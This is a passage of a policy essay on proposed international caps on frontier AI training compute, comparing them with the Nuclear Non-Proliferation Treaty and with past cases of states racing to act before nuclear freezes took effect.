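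India's reply was the least worried. IT ministry sources said on 21 September that there was no reason to pause any Indian research because "we are not at the frontier end of it." They accepted that the safety problems were real and said the government was tightening the rules on reporting incidents, but they treated the debate as one about other countries' models. A government that feared being locked in below the frontier would be unlikely to react this way. The reaction may also be mistaken, since a low cap would soon constrain India's own models.

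Ravi Venkatesan, who heads an Indian research institute, gave an economic argument for the same position in *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’*, an article by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. If India alone held back, he said, foreign companies would still sell AI to Indian customers, and only Indian firms and workers would lose. This is a good argument against acting alone, but a weaker one against a cap that also binds the foreign companies.

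A commentator did state the fear of lock-in outright. MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, a column in an Indian newspaper, argues that a pause "cannot become a device for American and Chinese companies to preserve their lead". MK still wants a pause, with independent evaluators inside the companies and agreed capability thresholds. He complains that the leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies, meeting in New Delhi that month, recognised AI's risks in their declaration but offered no restraint on frontier development. Because he fears lock-in, he asks for countries without leading laboratories to have a say, but he doesn't ask India to build a larger model before the pause begins.

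In these September statements, no Korean, Indian or EU official named a cap or any other treaty limit as a reason to build a national model. This is evidence against the claim, particularly in Bae's case, because a warning about permanent lock-in would have strengthened his argument. It is not conclusive, because the sample covers only three governments, leaves out the UAE, Japan and Switzerland, and relies on anonymous officials for India. The pacing proposals were also aimed first at companies, so officials did not have to say what they would do if a treaty limited their own countries.

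The statements also came before Xi Jinping met Trump in Washington in late September, where the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, so they can't show how Seoul, New Delhi or Brussels regards that dialogue. If the talks turned to limits on training, the governments left out would have a much more specific reason to worry about their rank. Their next budgets and diplomatic requests would then be better evidence of whether they do than anything they said in September.

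### The case against answering dependence with a model

Some critics accept that dependence on American models is dangerous but think a national model is the wrong remedy. The models that governments most want to replace are also the hardest to match. Washington withheld Mythos 5 because it was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, and Bae has admitted that Korea's models are not at that level. Even Ha, who wants Korea to keep building, said the government should review whether its national foundation model project still serves its original purpose and can narrow the gap. The think-tank director who recalled 1974 says that ending dependence on frontier models is unrealistic for the foreseeable future. He wants India to have enough capacity of its own for dependence to become "a calculated choice".

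Using several suppliers is a cheaper remedy, and The Dong-A Ilbo's column recommends it. But the suppliers would have to be in different countries. A Korean company that switched from Anthropic to OpenAI in June 2026 would have found the same government restricting OpenAI's newest model too. Real diversification would have to include Chinese, open-weight or domestic models, and a government might trust only open-weight and domestic ones for sensitive work.

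The column also suggests becoming a partner that the leading states can't do without. It notes that the Netherlands has a seat at every major negotiation on export controls because of the chip-equipment maker ASML. Winter-Levy and his co-authors recommend the same approach to some middle powers in case AI advances quickly and the best models are hard to copy, since Washington would then have the incentive and the ability to restrict access. But few countries have a company like ASML, and none can create one in a few years. India's market gives it another source of leverage, as it is the second largest for Anthropic's Claude models after the United States. However, India accounts for only 5.8% of use on Claude.ai, and the June order still applied to Indians.

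Von der Leyen's strategy of benefiting from AI through adoption carries a different risk. If European hospitals, factories and energy grids come to rely on foreign frontier models, Europe will benefit more from those models but will also suffer more if it loses access. Wide adoption therefore makes a fallback more valuable. A weaker model could be enough, since a hospital could keep many services running on one it controls.

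This leaves national models a limited role in areas where a government can't tolerate an interruption and a less capable model would do. The Dong-A Ilbo's column names defence, government and security as such areas. Korea's planned cybersecurity model, adapted from one the country already has, is meant to fill such a role. It would not need to be a frontier model, and a cap on new training would mainly limit later upgrades.

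## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes and the dispute over Article VI

Governments that worry about a permanent second rank in AI already hold that rank in nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Diplomats and lawyers still disagree about what Article VI, the treaty's promise of disarmament talks, requires. Anyone who drafts a compute cap will have to decide what to promise the states it would keep in second rank.

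### What each side undertook

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states met that definition, though the treaty doesn't name them: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. France and China didn't join until 1992, but they still qualified as nuclear-weapon states.

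| Article | Who owes it | What they owe | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear states get them | At once |
| II | Non-nuclear states | Not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons | At once |
| III | Non-nuclear states | To accept inspections (safeguards) on all their peaceful nuclear material | For original members, talks within 180 days and an agreement in force within 18 months of their start |
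| IV | All members | To facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology | None |
| VI | All members | To pursue negotiations on ending the arms race and on disarmament | "An early date" for the arms race, none for disarmament |

The non-nuclear states therefore had about two years to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article III doesn't require inspections in the nuclear-weapon states, and nobody is responsible for checking whether a government is negotiating in good faith. The closest check on Article VI is the conference that members can hold every five years to review how the treaty is working.

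Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The member must explain its decision to the other members and the UN Security Council, but the article doesn't require it to give up reactors or material acquired as a member. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, a departing state would have to disable or hand over its large chip clusters.

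The five also have more say over amendments. An amendment needs a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every member then on the IAEA's board. Each of the five therefore has a veto, but so do the other board members, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Every member had an equal vote, however, on how long the treaty would last. Article X set an initial term of 25 years, after which a simple majority would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period.

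### What the non-nuclear states sought in 1965–68

The nuclear-weapon states' first drafts dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons. The articles on peaceful use and disarmament came later, when non-nuclear states joined the negotiation, according to an Arms Control Association review of legal scholar Daniel Joyner's book on the treaty.

Christopher Ford, a lawyer who spoke for the United States at the 2005 review conference, traces the treaty's negotiation in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007). In 1965, India, Sweden and others wanted to link the treaty to nuclear disarmament measures. India and Egypt (then the United Arab Republic) went further and asked for cuts in existing stocks. The Americans and Soviets refused, arguing that a formal link could wreck both the treaty and disarmament efforts.

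Even the other non-aligned states on the negotiating committee didn't support the demand for cuts. In September 1965, all eight non-aligned members signed a memorandum asking that a treaty be "coupled with or followed by tangible steps" to limit and reduce arsenals. By accepting "or followed by", they gave up most of what India had wanted, because the steps could be left until after the treaty and might never be taken.

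The United States offered a review conference instead of disarmament steps, so that members could raise the matter if arsenals kept growing. In 1967, Canada suggested a declaration of intent, and the two superpowers put one in the preamble. Most of the committee's non-nuclear members still wanted more, and Mexico proposed an article obliging members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards a list of specific goals. On 11 March 1968, the negotiators settled the wording of Article VI, which kept Mexico's phrase but omitted the list of goals.

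On peaceful use, Ford (2011) recalls in *Misinterpreting the NPT* that Mexico asked for a right to use nuclear energy "in any manner" and didn't get it. He adds that the drafters also rejected attempts to create a real right to be supplied, so Article IV leaves suppliers free to choose what they share. The non-nuclear states did better on duration. The American and Soviet drafts of 1967 had no time limit, but the final treaty had one of 25 years.

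The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to a reprint of the UN document, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). The IAEA lists India, Brazil and Argentina among the states that abstained. France also abstained, so doubts about the treaty were not limited to the states it put in the lower class.

### What Article VI requires

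Article VI is a single sentence that begins "Each of the Parties", so it binds Mexico as well as the United States. The parties undertake "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on effective measures to stop the nuclear arms race and achieve nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would cover conventional weapons too. The phrase "at an early date" applies to stopping the arms race, and the article sets no date for the other two goals.

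Ford reads this wording literally. In his view, a state that honestly seeks negotiations has complied, even if other governments refuse to talk or the talks fail. He notes that the drafters wrote plain commands in Articles I to III and could have written here that the parties shall conclude negotiations. He also argues that nobody has to disarm until there is a treaty on general disarmament, because the preamble places the elimination of nuclear weapons under such a treaty. The American negotiator Gerard Smith said at the time that the article "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement".

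In a non-binding advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice (1996) found that Article VI requires members to conclude disarmament negotiations as well as pursue them. The General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons, but the judges also described Article VI as "an obligation to achieve a precise result", namely nuclear disarmament in all its aspects. Disarmament campaigners rely heavily on this finding. Reaching Critical Will's *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion* presents it as an obligation on every state that has nuclear weapons to disarm completely.

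Ford objects that nobody had asked the court what Article VI means, so its remarks carry little weight as precedent. The court's reading is also hard to apply in practice, because no state can conclude a treaty alone. If Washington made a serious offer and Beijing rejected it, the reading would not show which of them had broken the rule. Ford has the better argument about the text and the drafting history, although he had a position to defend, since he also considers America's record on Article VI excellent.

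*The Origin and Interpretation of Article VI* (2008), a reply to Ford, accepts many of his points as a matter of contract law but treats the article mainly as a political commitment, part of the exchange that made the treaty possible, regardless of what a court could enforce. Joyner goes further and regards non-proliferation, peaceful use and disarmament as the treaty's three equal purposes. Ford replies that American diplomats popularised the idea of "three pillars" only in the 1980s, to draw attention away from disarmament. He thinks treaties sometimes contain "empty, feel-good palliatives" that let the losing side claim it won something.

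Such a commitment can still cause trouble later, because governments that gave up a weapon in return for it won't treat it as empty. Even under Ford's narrow reading of the duty, a nuclear power that refused all talks would be hard to defend. But governments can usually point to an offer of their own that someone else turned down. In 2026, the United States said it had proposed multilateral talks, and China said it had no interest in them. Russia and China complained that the United States had passed up chances to replace New START, which limited American and Russian arsenals until it expired that February. Without an agreed test of good faith, each side could accuse the other of breaking Article VI.

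### The arsenals and the review conferences

When the NPT opened for signature in 1968, the world had nearly 40,000 nuclear warheads, about three-quarters of them American. The number peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. By January 2025, it had fallen to 12,241, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The United States and Russia held 90% of them.

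These figures support both sides of the dispute. The total grew by about three-quarters after the superpowers promised to negotiate, so the arms race didn't end at an early date. It did end eventually, and today's total is less than a third of what it was in 1968. According to the 2008 reply to Ford, that part of Article VI was accomplished by 1991, when Washington and Moscow signed the first START treaty. But the five still have nuclear weapons, some of them are enlarging their arsenals, and no treaty now limits the two largest.

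The treaty's first 25 years ended in 1995, and on 11 May its members extended it indefinitely. They also agreed on a more thorough review process, on principles that included completing a nuclear test ban by 1996, and on a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. By accepting indefinite extension, the non-nuclear states gave up the option of threatening to renew the treaty for only a few years at a time if disarmament stalled. A dissatisfied member can now withhold its agreement at a review conference or leave the treaty, but both are poor ways to press for disarmament.

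Members then tried to make the promise more specific by agreeing on 13 practical steps in 2000 and a 64-point action plan in 2010. *Is the NPT too big to fail?* (Gaillot, 2026) counts these agreements among the treaty's successes. The 13 steps included an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals. They also called for preserving the treaty limiting missile defences, which the United States left in 2002, and for bringing the test ban into force, which has still not happened.

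Joyner treats the 13 steps as part of the standard for judging compliance with Article VI. Ford answers that nothing in them suggests governments meant to settle what the treaty legally requires. He warns that governments would stop agreeing to conference texts if they expected those texts to bind them later. If he is right, the detailed commitments are only political, and the legal obligation in Article VI remains vague. Ford also reads Joyner as implying that failure to take the steps might release non-nuclear states from their promise not to build nuclear weapons, which would put the whole treaty at risk.

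Disputes over disarmament marked three of the first six review conferences, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarmament*. More recent conferences failed over regional conflicts. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle Eastern zone, and that Russia objected in 2022 to passages about its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

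In July 2017, 122 non-nuclear states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, bans the weapons for all its members. It came into force in 2021. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the ban binds only states that had no nuclear weapons to give up.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 also failed to agree on a text. It was the third in a row to fail, which had never happened before (Elbahtimy, 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*). The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, revised his draft four times and cut it from 13 pages to 8, but did not put it forward because he knew he lacked a consensus.

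The main obstacle was a line stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected the language and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

By then, the section on disarmament was already much weaker. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists passages that were removed or weakened, including those on the urgency of disarmament, criticism of growing and modernised arsenals, a successor to New START, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely doesn't entitle the five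 to keep their weapons indefinitely. Many non-nuclear states fear they conceded that entitlement in 1995.

Observers disagree about what went wrong at the 2026 review conference. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and thinks review conferences should not focus on such issues. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, considers this explanation misleading because the draft had serious shortcomings. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear-weapon states' resistance to serious talks on disarmament. Goodman's account explains why the conference reached no agreement. But even if Iran and the United States had settled their dispute, the members would have adopted a text that asked the five for little more than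 "constructive dialogue".

The non-nuclear states did lose one useful reform through the failure. Under the draft, the five nuclear-weapon states would have had to discuss their national reports in person with other members at the next conference, in 2031. The United States proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process separately, and Japan supported this. Russia and China objected, so the conference adopted neither these paragraphs nor the rest of the draft, though the treaty remains in force.

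### Does slow disarmament weaken the treaty?

After the conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the nuclear-weapon states were wrong to assume that others would keep their side of the bargain if the five neglected Article VI. Ford suspects that governments often complain about disarmament to excuse breaches of the non-proliferation rules. Iran's behaviour in 2026 fits his description, since its delegate accused the Western nuclear powers of a "manifest violation" while Iran faced accusations of breaking its safeguards agreement. But Ireland, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa said jointly that they had expected more flexibility from the five, and their complaint is harder to dismiss.

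In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (*International Security*, Winter 2012/13), the American political scientist Jeffrey Knopf examined the claim that disarmament wins support for non-proliferation. Sceptics hold that states decide on other grounds, such as their own security. Knopf concluded that there is probably a link, but a modest one that other considerations can outweigh.

The history of the arsenals is consistent with that but can't prove it. Nearly all the remaining states joined the NPT while warhead numbers were falling, but the end of the Cold War contributed to both. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and then tested a bomb, although the American and Russian arsenals had been shrinking for years.

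A count of new nuclear states may also miss the effect. A disappointed member can keep its promise not to build weapons and still oppose stricter inspections or tighter export rules. Under a compute cap, non-leading states that felt cheated might behave similarly. Most of them couldn't train a forbidden model, but they could be slow to report data centres or to stop chip smugglers, and a cap would depend on their help with both.

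### What a compute cap would have in common with the NPT

A cap that exempts existing models, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, would sort states by what they had built before a cutoff date, as the NPT does. India tested its first nuclear device in 1974, after the NPT's cutoff, so nothing it does later can make it a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Miotti's 2023 draft AI treaty contains promises without dates. It borrows the language of Article VI almost directly. Members would "pursue in good faith negotiations" on ending an AI arms race and preventing another. A separate article obliges them to work in good faith on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI around the world, but it doesn't specify an amount, a date or a body to decide whether they have done enough.

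The borrowed phrase would do less damage in Miotti's treaty than it did in the NPT. The main ban would require the leading states to give up their largest models, so their disarmament would not depend on good-faith negotiations. The vague wording would matter most for benefits, to which non-leading states would have a weak claim. Scher and colleagues' draft is closer to the NPT because the leading states would keep their old models and the halt has no fixed end.

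Voting under a compute cap agreement could be more unequal than under the NPT. The five nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment to the NPT, but they can't impose one on a member that refuses to ratify it. If a council of the United States and China governed the compute agreement, the two could change the rules for everyone else.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The largest difference from the NPT is that a uniform compute cap would restrict the leading states from its first day. A rough nuclear equivalent would have let the five nuclear-weapon states keep their warheads in 1968 but forbidden them to add more. The world total would then have stayed near 40,000 instead of reaching 70,000. India and other non-aligned states asked for an end to the build-up and got only a promise to negotiate. A compute cap would also require inspectors to enter American and Chinese data centres, whereas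 Article III of the NPT requires inspections only in non-nuclear states.

This makes a uniform cap fairer than the NPT and much harder to agree on. The NPT let the five nuclear-weapon states continue almost everything they were doing at the time, and all five had an interest in preventing other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. A cap would stop work that companies in the leading states expect to be enormously profitable. If negotiators exempted those states to get their signatures, most of this difference between a cap and the NPT would disappear.

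Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the nuclear comparison more broadly. They first argue that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI could be useful in nearly every industry. Under the NPT, a country can give up the bomb and still have nuclear power stations. The peaceful and dangerous uses of a very capable AI model are much harder to separate, since the same model may help with both drug research and breaking into computers. A state that accepted a cap might therefore give up more than a non-nuclear state did, and would have more reason to ask for something in return.

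Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, which suppliers can withhold. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, China may learn to make better ones, and more efficient methods let developers use fewer. Belfield reaches the opposite conclusion about supply in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He reports that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies.

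Belfield's figures show that governments can control chip sales at least as easily as sales of nuclear equipment. They don't show that governments can control a trained model, which is easy to copy. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training across distant machines.

Copying AI models makes enforcement harder, but it also narrows the gap between the two classes. Any country can download an open-weight model that cost its developer millions, while non-nuclear states have no comparable way to obtain a warhead. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, describes downloading open models as one of the main ways the Global South can obtain AI capability. He cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offered the graphics processors that AI needs. A treaty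 that also restricted open models would deepen the inequality and, he argues, push users towards unsupervised suppliers. Gomes nevertheless wants an institution that does for AI some of what the IAEA does for nuclear technology, partly through checks built into chips.

A nuclear explosion also marks possession more clearly than any training run could. Other states can detect a test and establish whether it happened before the treaty's cutoff of 1 January 1967. Setting a compute threshold at 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ FLOP is a matter of judgement, and whether a model near the threshold exceeds it depends on which operations the inspectors count.

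Horowitz and Kahn also point out that even an old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas the usefulness of AI rises gradually with performance. A country whose best model is two years old is at a disadvantage, but it isn't in the position of a country without the bomb. They allow that superintelligence, which they call an ambiguous and unproven concept, could give its creator a lasting advantage. Advocates of a cap, such as Scher and colleagues, fear such systems. The nuclear comparison therefore fits today's models poorly, but it would fit much better if a leading state had built something close to superintelligence before the cap took effect.

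Horowitz and Kahn instead recommend standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. These are better suited to technology that is already widespread and don't need to sort countries into two classes. But a standard for using AI safely would not stop anyone from training a more powerful model, so it can't replace a cap for people who think the training itself is the danger.

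Negotiators who still want a cap can borrow selectively from the NPT. Articles II and III set out what non-nuclear states must do and who checks that they do it. A compute treaty could define the leaders' obligations in the same way, for example by setting a date for deleting certain models and sending inspectors to confirm the deletion. It could also require all members to vote on renewal every few years, so that the other states would not give up their leverage for good in a single vote like the one in 1995.

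## How states reacted when a nuclear freeze was coming

Nuclear history offers some evidence on whether an announced compute cap would set off a rush to build. On three occasions, states knew that a new rule was coming and could still act before it took effect. India considered testing while other countries extended the NPT and negotiated a ban on nuclear tests. France and China carried out their last tests before that ban. Several countries became newly interested in enriching uranium after the United States proposed in 2004 to close the list of states that could do it. The timing in each case roughly fits the idea that states rush to act before a cap, but these governments also had rivals, elections and uranium markets to consider.

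### India and the 1968 treaty

By the time serious talks on the NPT began in 1965, India was already considering a nuclear explosion in response to China, which had attacked it in 1962 and tested a bomb in October 1964. Singh (1998) writes in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* that Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri began to look into an underground explosion after the Chinese test, with the 1962 war still on his mind. Jaswant Singh advised the prime minister who ordered India's 1998 nuclear tests, so his article is an insider's defence of them.

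The NPT's cut-off date for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so India could not have gained that status by rushing to test. India refused to sign because, in Singh's account, the treaty divided nuclear haves from have-nots and no great power would guarantee India's security. It tested its first device in May 1974.

India's 1974 test is therefore poor evidence that states rush to beat a deadline. It shows that a state that missed a past cut-off may still build a nuclear device if it has a strong enough reason. George Perkovich's history, *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999), attributes the test in large part to ambitious Indian scientists and domestic politics. Indira Gandhi's government was facing a national rail strike at the time.

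### The tests of May 1998

NPT members extended the treaty indefinitely in May 1995, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. India joined neither treaty. It carried out five underground nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan responded with its own tests at the end of the month.

Singh blames both treaties. He argues that the extension permanently legitimized the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states, so India could no longer keep its nuclear option in reserve. The test ban, in his view, merely ratified the nuclear status quo after the five had carried out more than 2,000 tests. He especially objects to the clause that the ban takes effect only if 44 named states, including India, join. He writes that India had to make sure restraint did not erode its nuclear option. A government that expected a compute cap to fix its rank could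 give the same reason for training a large model.

Legally, though, India could still have tested later. The extension removed the expiry date from a treaty India had never joined, and the clause Singh calls coercive let India block the test ban, which can't enter into force without India's ratification. The pressure was political. Every new signature made a later test more diplomatically damaging for India, and from September 1999 the states that had ratified the ban could meet to discuss how to bring it into force sooner.

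Indian officials may also have expected more time. In a discussion published as Outlook India's *The Pralay Mythology*, one speaker recalls that when India co-sponsored a UN resolution on the ban, the foreign secretary said a treaty was at least a decade away. The speaker also says India never intended to join. If so, the clause gave India a grievance but did not cause its refusal.

Perkovich's history contains better evidence than Singh's article that the closing window pushed India towards testing. In late 1995, seven months after the NPT's extension and in the middle of the test-ban talks, a Congress party government prepared to test. It held back after American satellites detected the work and Washington protested. Atal Bihari Vajpayee of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) authorised tests in May 1996, but his first government fell within two weeks. Two rival parties had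 come close to testing within six months. But Perkovich also reports that Indira Gandhi approved tests in 1982, long before any ban was near, and quickly changed her mind.

By 1998 the treaty had been open for 20 months without an Indian test. The government changed that March, when Vajpayee returned to office at the head of a BJP-led coalition, and India tested within two months. Singh denies that electoral politics played a part, arguing that one simple device would have satisfied voters, whereas India tested several types. His argument is fair as to the design of the tests, but it doesn't explain their date. Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* describes a consensus for nuclear weapons so strong that another government might well have tested sooner or later.

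China and Pakistan gave India a reason to want nuclear weapons regardless of the treaties. In a letter to President Clinton after the first tests, Vajpayee named those two countries, not the NPT, as his reasons. Singh describes Chinese nuclear help to Pakistan and says India was the only country between two nuclear powers. A critical essay in Himal, a South Asian magazine, argues that India was safer in 1998 than ten years earlier because its relations with China and other neighbours had improved. If that is right, the threat explains India's long-standing program better than it explains the timing of the tests.

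Like India, Pakistan and Israel were outside the NPT, were among the 44 states named in the test ban, and had limited time left to test. Yet Pakistan tested only after India had, and Israel signed the ban without ever testing openly. The treaties probably gave India more reason not to wait, but they would not have led to the tests without the older rivalry and a government willing to accept sanctions.

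After testing, India moved towards the test ban it had resisted by announcing a moratorium on further tests. It also said it was ready to negotiate a ban on producing more material for nuclear weapons. Singh wrote that India already met the test ban's basic obligation and that only its signature was missing, but India still hasn't signed.

### France and China before the test ban

France had stopped testing in 1992 under President François Mitterrand. In June 1995, a month after taking office, Jacques Chirac announced a final series of up to eight tests, to be finished by May 1996, and promised that France would then sign the test ban. France carried out six between September 1995 and January 1996, despite protests around the Pacific. The French government wanted to check a new warhead and collect data for computer simulations that could replace testing.

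China tested four days after the NPT's extension in May 1995, again that August, and twice more in the summer of 1996. In June 1996 it said it would test once more and then stop, and it began a moratorium the day after the last test. Both countries signed the treaty when it opened in September.

The French test series is the clearest example of a state acting because a ban was near. Chirac broke a moratorium, chose an end date that fitted the negotiations and explained what he needed before testing became impossible. The change of president also mattered, since Mitterrand had faced the same talks and kept the moratorium. China's record is weaker evidence of a rush, because China had tested once or twice a year since 1992 and continued at about that pace until the deadline.

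Both countries wanted to gather knowledge they could keep using after the ban. They were not trying to escape a lower rank, because the NPT already recognised them as nuclear-weapon states. The closest AI counterpart would be an American or Chinese company that completed its largest training run just before a cap, since the company could keep the model and what it had learned from the run. A non-leading state might try the same, but it would have much less to complete.

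### The proposal to close the list of enriching states

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and most power reactors need fuel with several times as much. Enrichment raises that share, and a country that can enrich uranium for reactors can also produce material for a bomb. The NPT allows members to enrich for peaceful purposes. In February 2004, after investigators exposed a nuclear black market run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, President George W. Bush proposed restricting enrichment technology.

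He asked the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main exporters of nuclear technology, not to sell equipment for enrichment or for reprocessing (separating plutonium from used fuel) to any state without "full-scale, functioning" plants. States that gave up both activities would get reliable access to fuel at a reasonable price. This proposal is the closest nuclear parallel to a compute cap that spares the leaders, because it divided states by what they had already built, covered a technology with civilian uses, and offered access in return for restraint.

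The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, which the administration announced in February 2006, called the two classes supplier nations and user nations. *Joining nuclear club will be a test of trust* (Kelly, 2006) lists the proposed suppliers as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China and Japan. They would provide user nations with reactors and fuel and take back the used fuel.

According to a Congressional Research Service report (2008), the US administration left "full-scale" undefined, so it was unclear whether Iran's program might one day qualify. The report infers that the delay in settling the dividing line gave Canada, South Africa, Argentina and Australia an incentive to speed up their plans so that it would not exclude them.

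| State | Position before the proposal | Reaction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | A small plant that had run from 1983 to 1989 | Announced in August 2006 that it would restart the plant | A pilot plant, enriching small quantities by 2015 |
| Australia | Very large uranium reserves; no plant | Opened an inquiry into nuclear energy in June 2006 | No plant |
| Canada | Over a quarter of the world's uranium; no plant | Fought the export ban and joined the partnership late | No plant |
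| South Africa | Uranium deposits; an older plant, since dismantled | Declined to join the partnership in 2007 and sought a centrifuge plant | No plant |

### Argentina's restart

Argentina is the only one of the four that built anything. The day before its government announced that it would restart uranium enrichment, Ambassador Elsa Kelly, a senior foreign ministry official, explained the plan to American diplomats. Their cable, U.S. Embassy Buenos Aires' *Argentina to Expand Nuclear Power Sector, Restart Domestic Uranium Enrichment* (2006), records that Argentina wanted fuel for its own reactors and hoped to join the few exporters one day. Kelly rejected a six-country plan for guaranteed fuel because it would have required Argentina to give up inalienable rights under the NPT.

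The embassy attributed the restart to shrinking oil and gas reserves, thousands of promised jobs and a presidential election in 2007, rather than to fear of exclusion. It also noted that Argentina's long-standing enrichment research would have disqualified the country from the fuel guarantee anyway. Under Bush's proposal, Argentina was too advanced to receive the benefits but probably not advanced enough to count as a supplier. A country with a modest national AI model could end up in the same position if a treaty reserved benefits for states without programs and privileges for states at the frontier.

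Energy needs explain the new reactors in Argentina's plan better than they explain the enrichment plant. The Congressional Research Service says that a plant serving only a few reactors would appear to make no economic sense, because one large plant can supply up to a quarter of the world market. Argentina had two working reactors, and its original plant had a capacity of about 20,000 separative work units (the industry's measure of enrichment effort) a year. American operators needed about 13 million units in 2006 for roughly 104 reactors, or about 125,000 each, so the Argentine plant could have met about a sixth of an average American reactor's needs.

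Independence and prestige are more convincing motives for a plant of that size. *Perspectives on the Evolving Nuclear Order* describes the quantities as small, and a table from DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, classes the plant as a pilot. When the plant was formally reactivated in 2010, President Cristina Fernández called enrichment "a right that we should never have resigned" (World Nuclear News, *Argentina celebrates enrichment plant reactivation*). In 2015 she declared the country back in a "select club of 11 countries" (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Argentina announced restart of the Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant*, 2015).

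An American embassy spokeswoman said the United States had no objection to the restart as long as Argentina did not export the technology, according to MercoPress' *US supports Argentina's nuclear program, but?* (2006). The United States had announced its rule two years earlier, and making an exception for a friendly country gave other countries a reason to ask for one too.

### Australia, Canada and South Africa

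Australia's prime minister, John Howard, came closer than any Argentine official to confirming the American report's inference. In the interview with Kelly, he said that the partnership's development was itself a reason to look more closely at processing uranium. He wanted Australia to have a view from the beginning so that it could influence the plan, and he said that "making noises" about enrichment would alert the Americans to its position. Australia was hedging as a way to bargain, which required no more than an inquiry.

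Howard also had a commercial motive. He compared uranium with wool, which Australia used to export raw and buy back processed at a much higher price. He thought any American government would accept an Australian plant, so he can't have been very afraid of exclusion. The inquiry's report in December 2006 stressed the high cost of enrichment. A year later Howard lost an election to the Labor Party, whose leaders opposed nuclear power, according to the Arms Control Association.

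Canada defended its right to enrich uranium but has never used it. Arms Control Association's *Bush Nuclear Fuel-Cycle Program Suffers Blows* says that Ottawa stayed out of the partnership until November 2007 amid controversy over whether it would have to take back other countries' used fuel and limit its own enrichment. By then Washington had said that members would not have to give up enrichment. In April 2008 the administration also dropped its campaign for an export ban, which King (2008), in *U.S. Ends Effort to Ban Sale Of Enrichment Technology*, attributes to heavy Canadian pressure. Yet Canada has no enrichment plant, according to Ivey Business Review's *The Missing Link in Canada’s Nuclear Chain*, and WISE Uranium Project's *New Uranium Conversion/Enrichment and Nuclear Fuel Plant Projects* listed no Canadian project in April 2026.

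South Africa spoke most firmly. In September 2007, a senior energy official said the country wanted a centrifuge plant at home using foreign partners' technology, and would develop its own if it couldn't get theirs. The companies that owned such technology were generally unwilling to share it, and South Africa never built the plant. The official in charge of the American program claimed that South Africa had misunderstood whether it would have to give up enrichment. If so, the program's vague terms contributed to South Africa's reaction.

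Rising uranium prices are a strong rival explanation for all three exporters. The Congressional Research Service reports that the price rose from about $7 a pound in 2000 to more than $75 in 2007, and that tightening supplies prompted plans for new fuel plants around the world. A country with large deposits would have considered enrichment in those years even without an American proposal. *Failure of GNEP strategy* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2008) combines the two explanations by asking why a uranium exporter would accept a rule that kept it out of a more profitable business.

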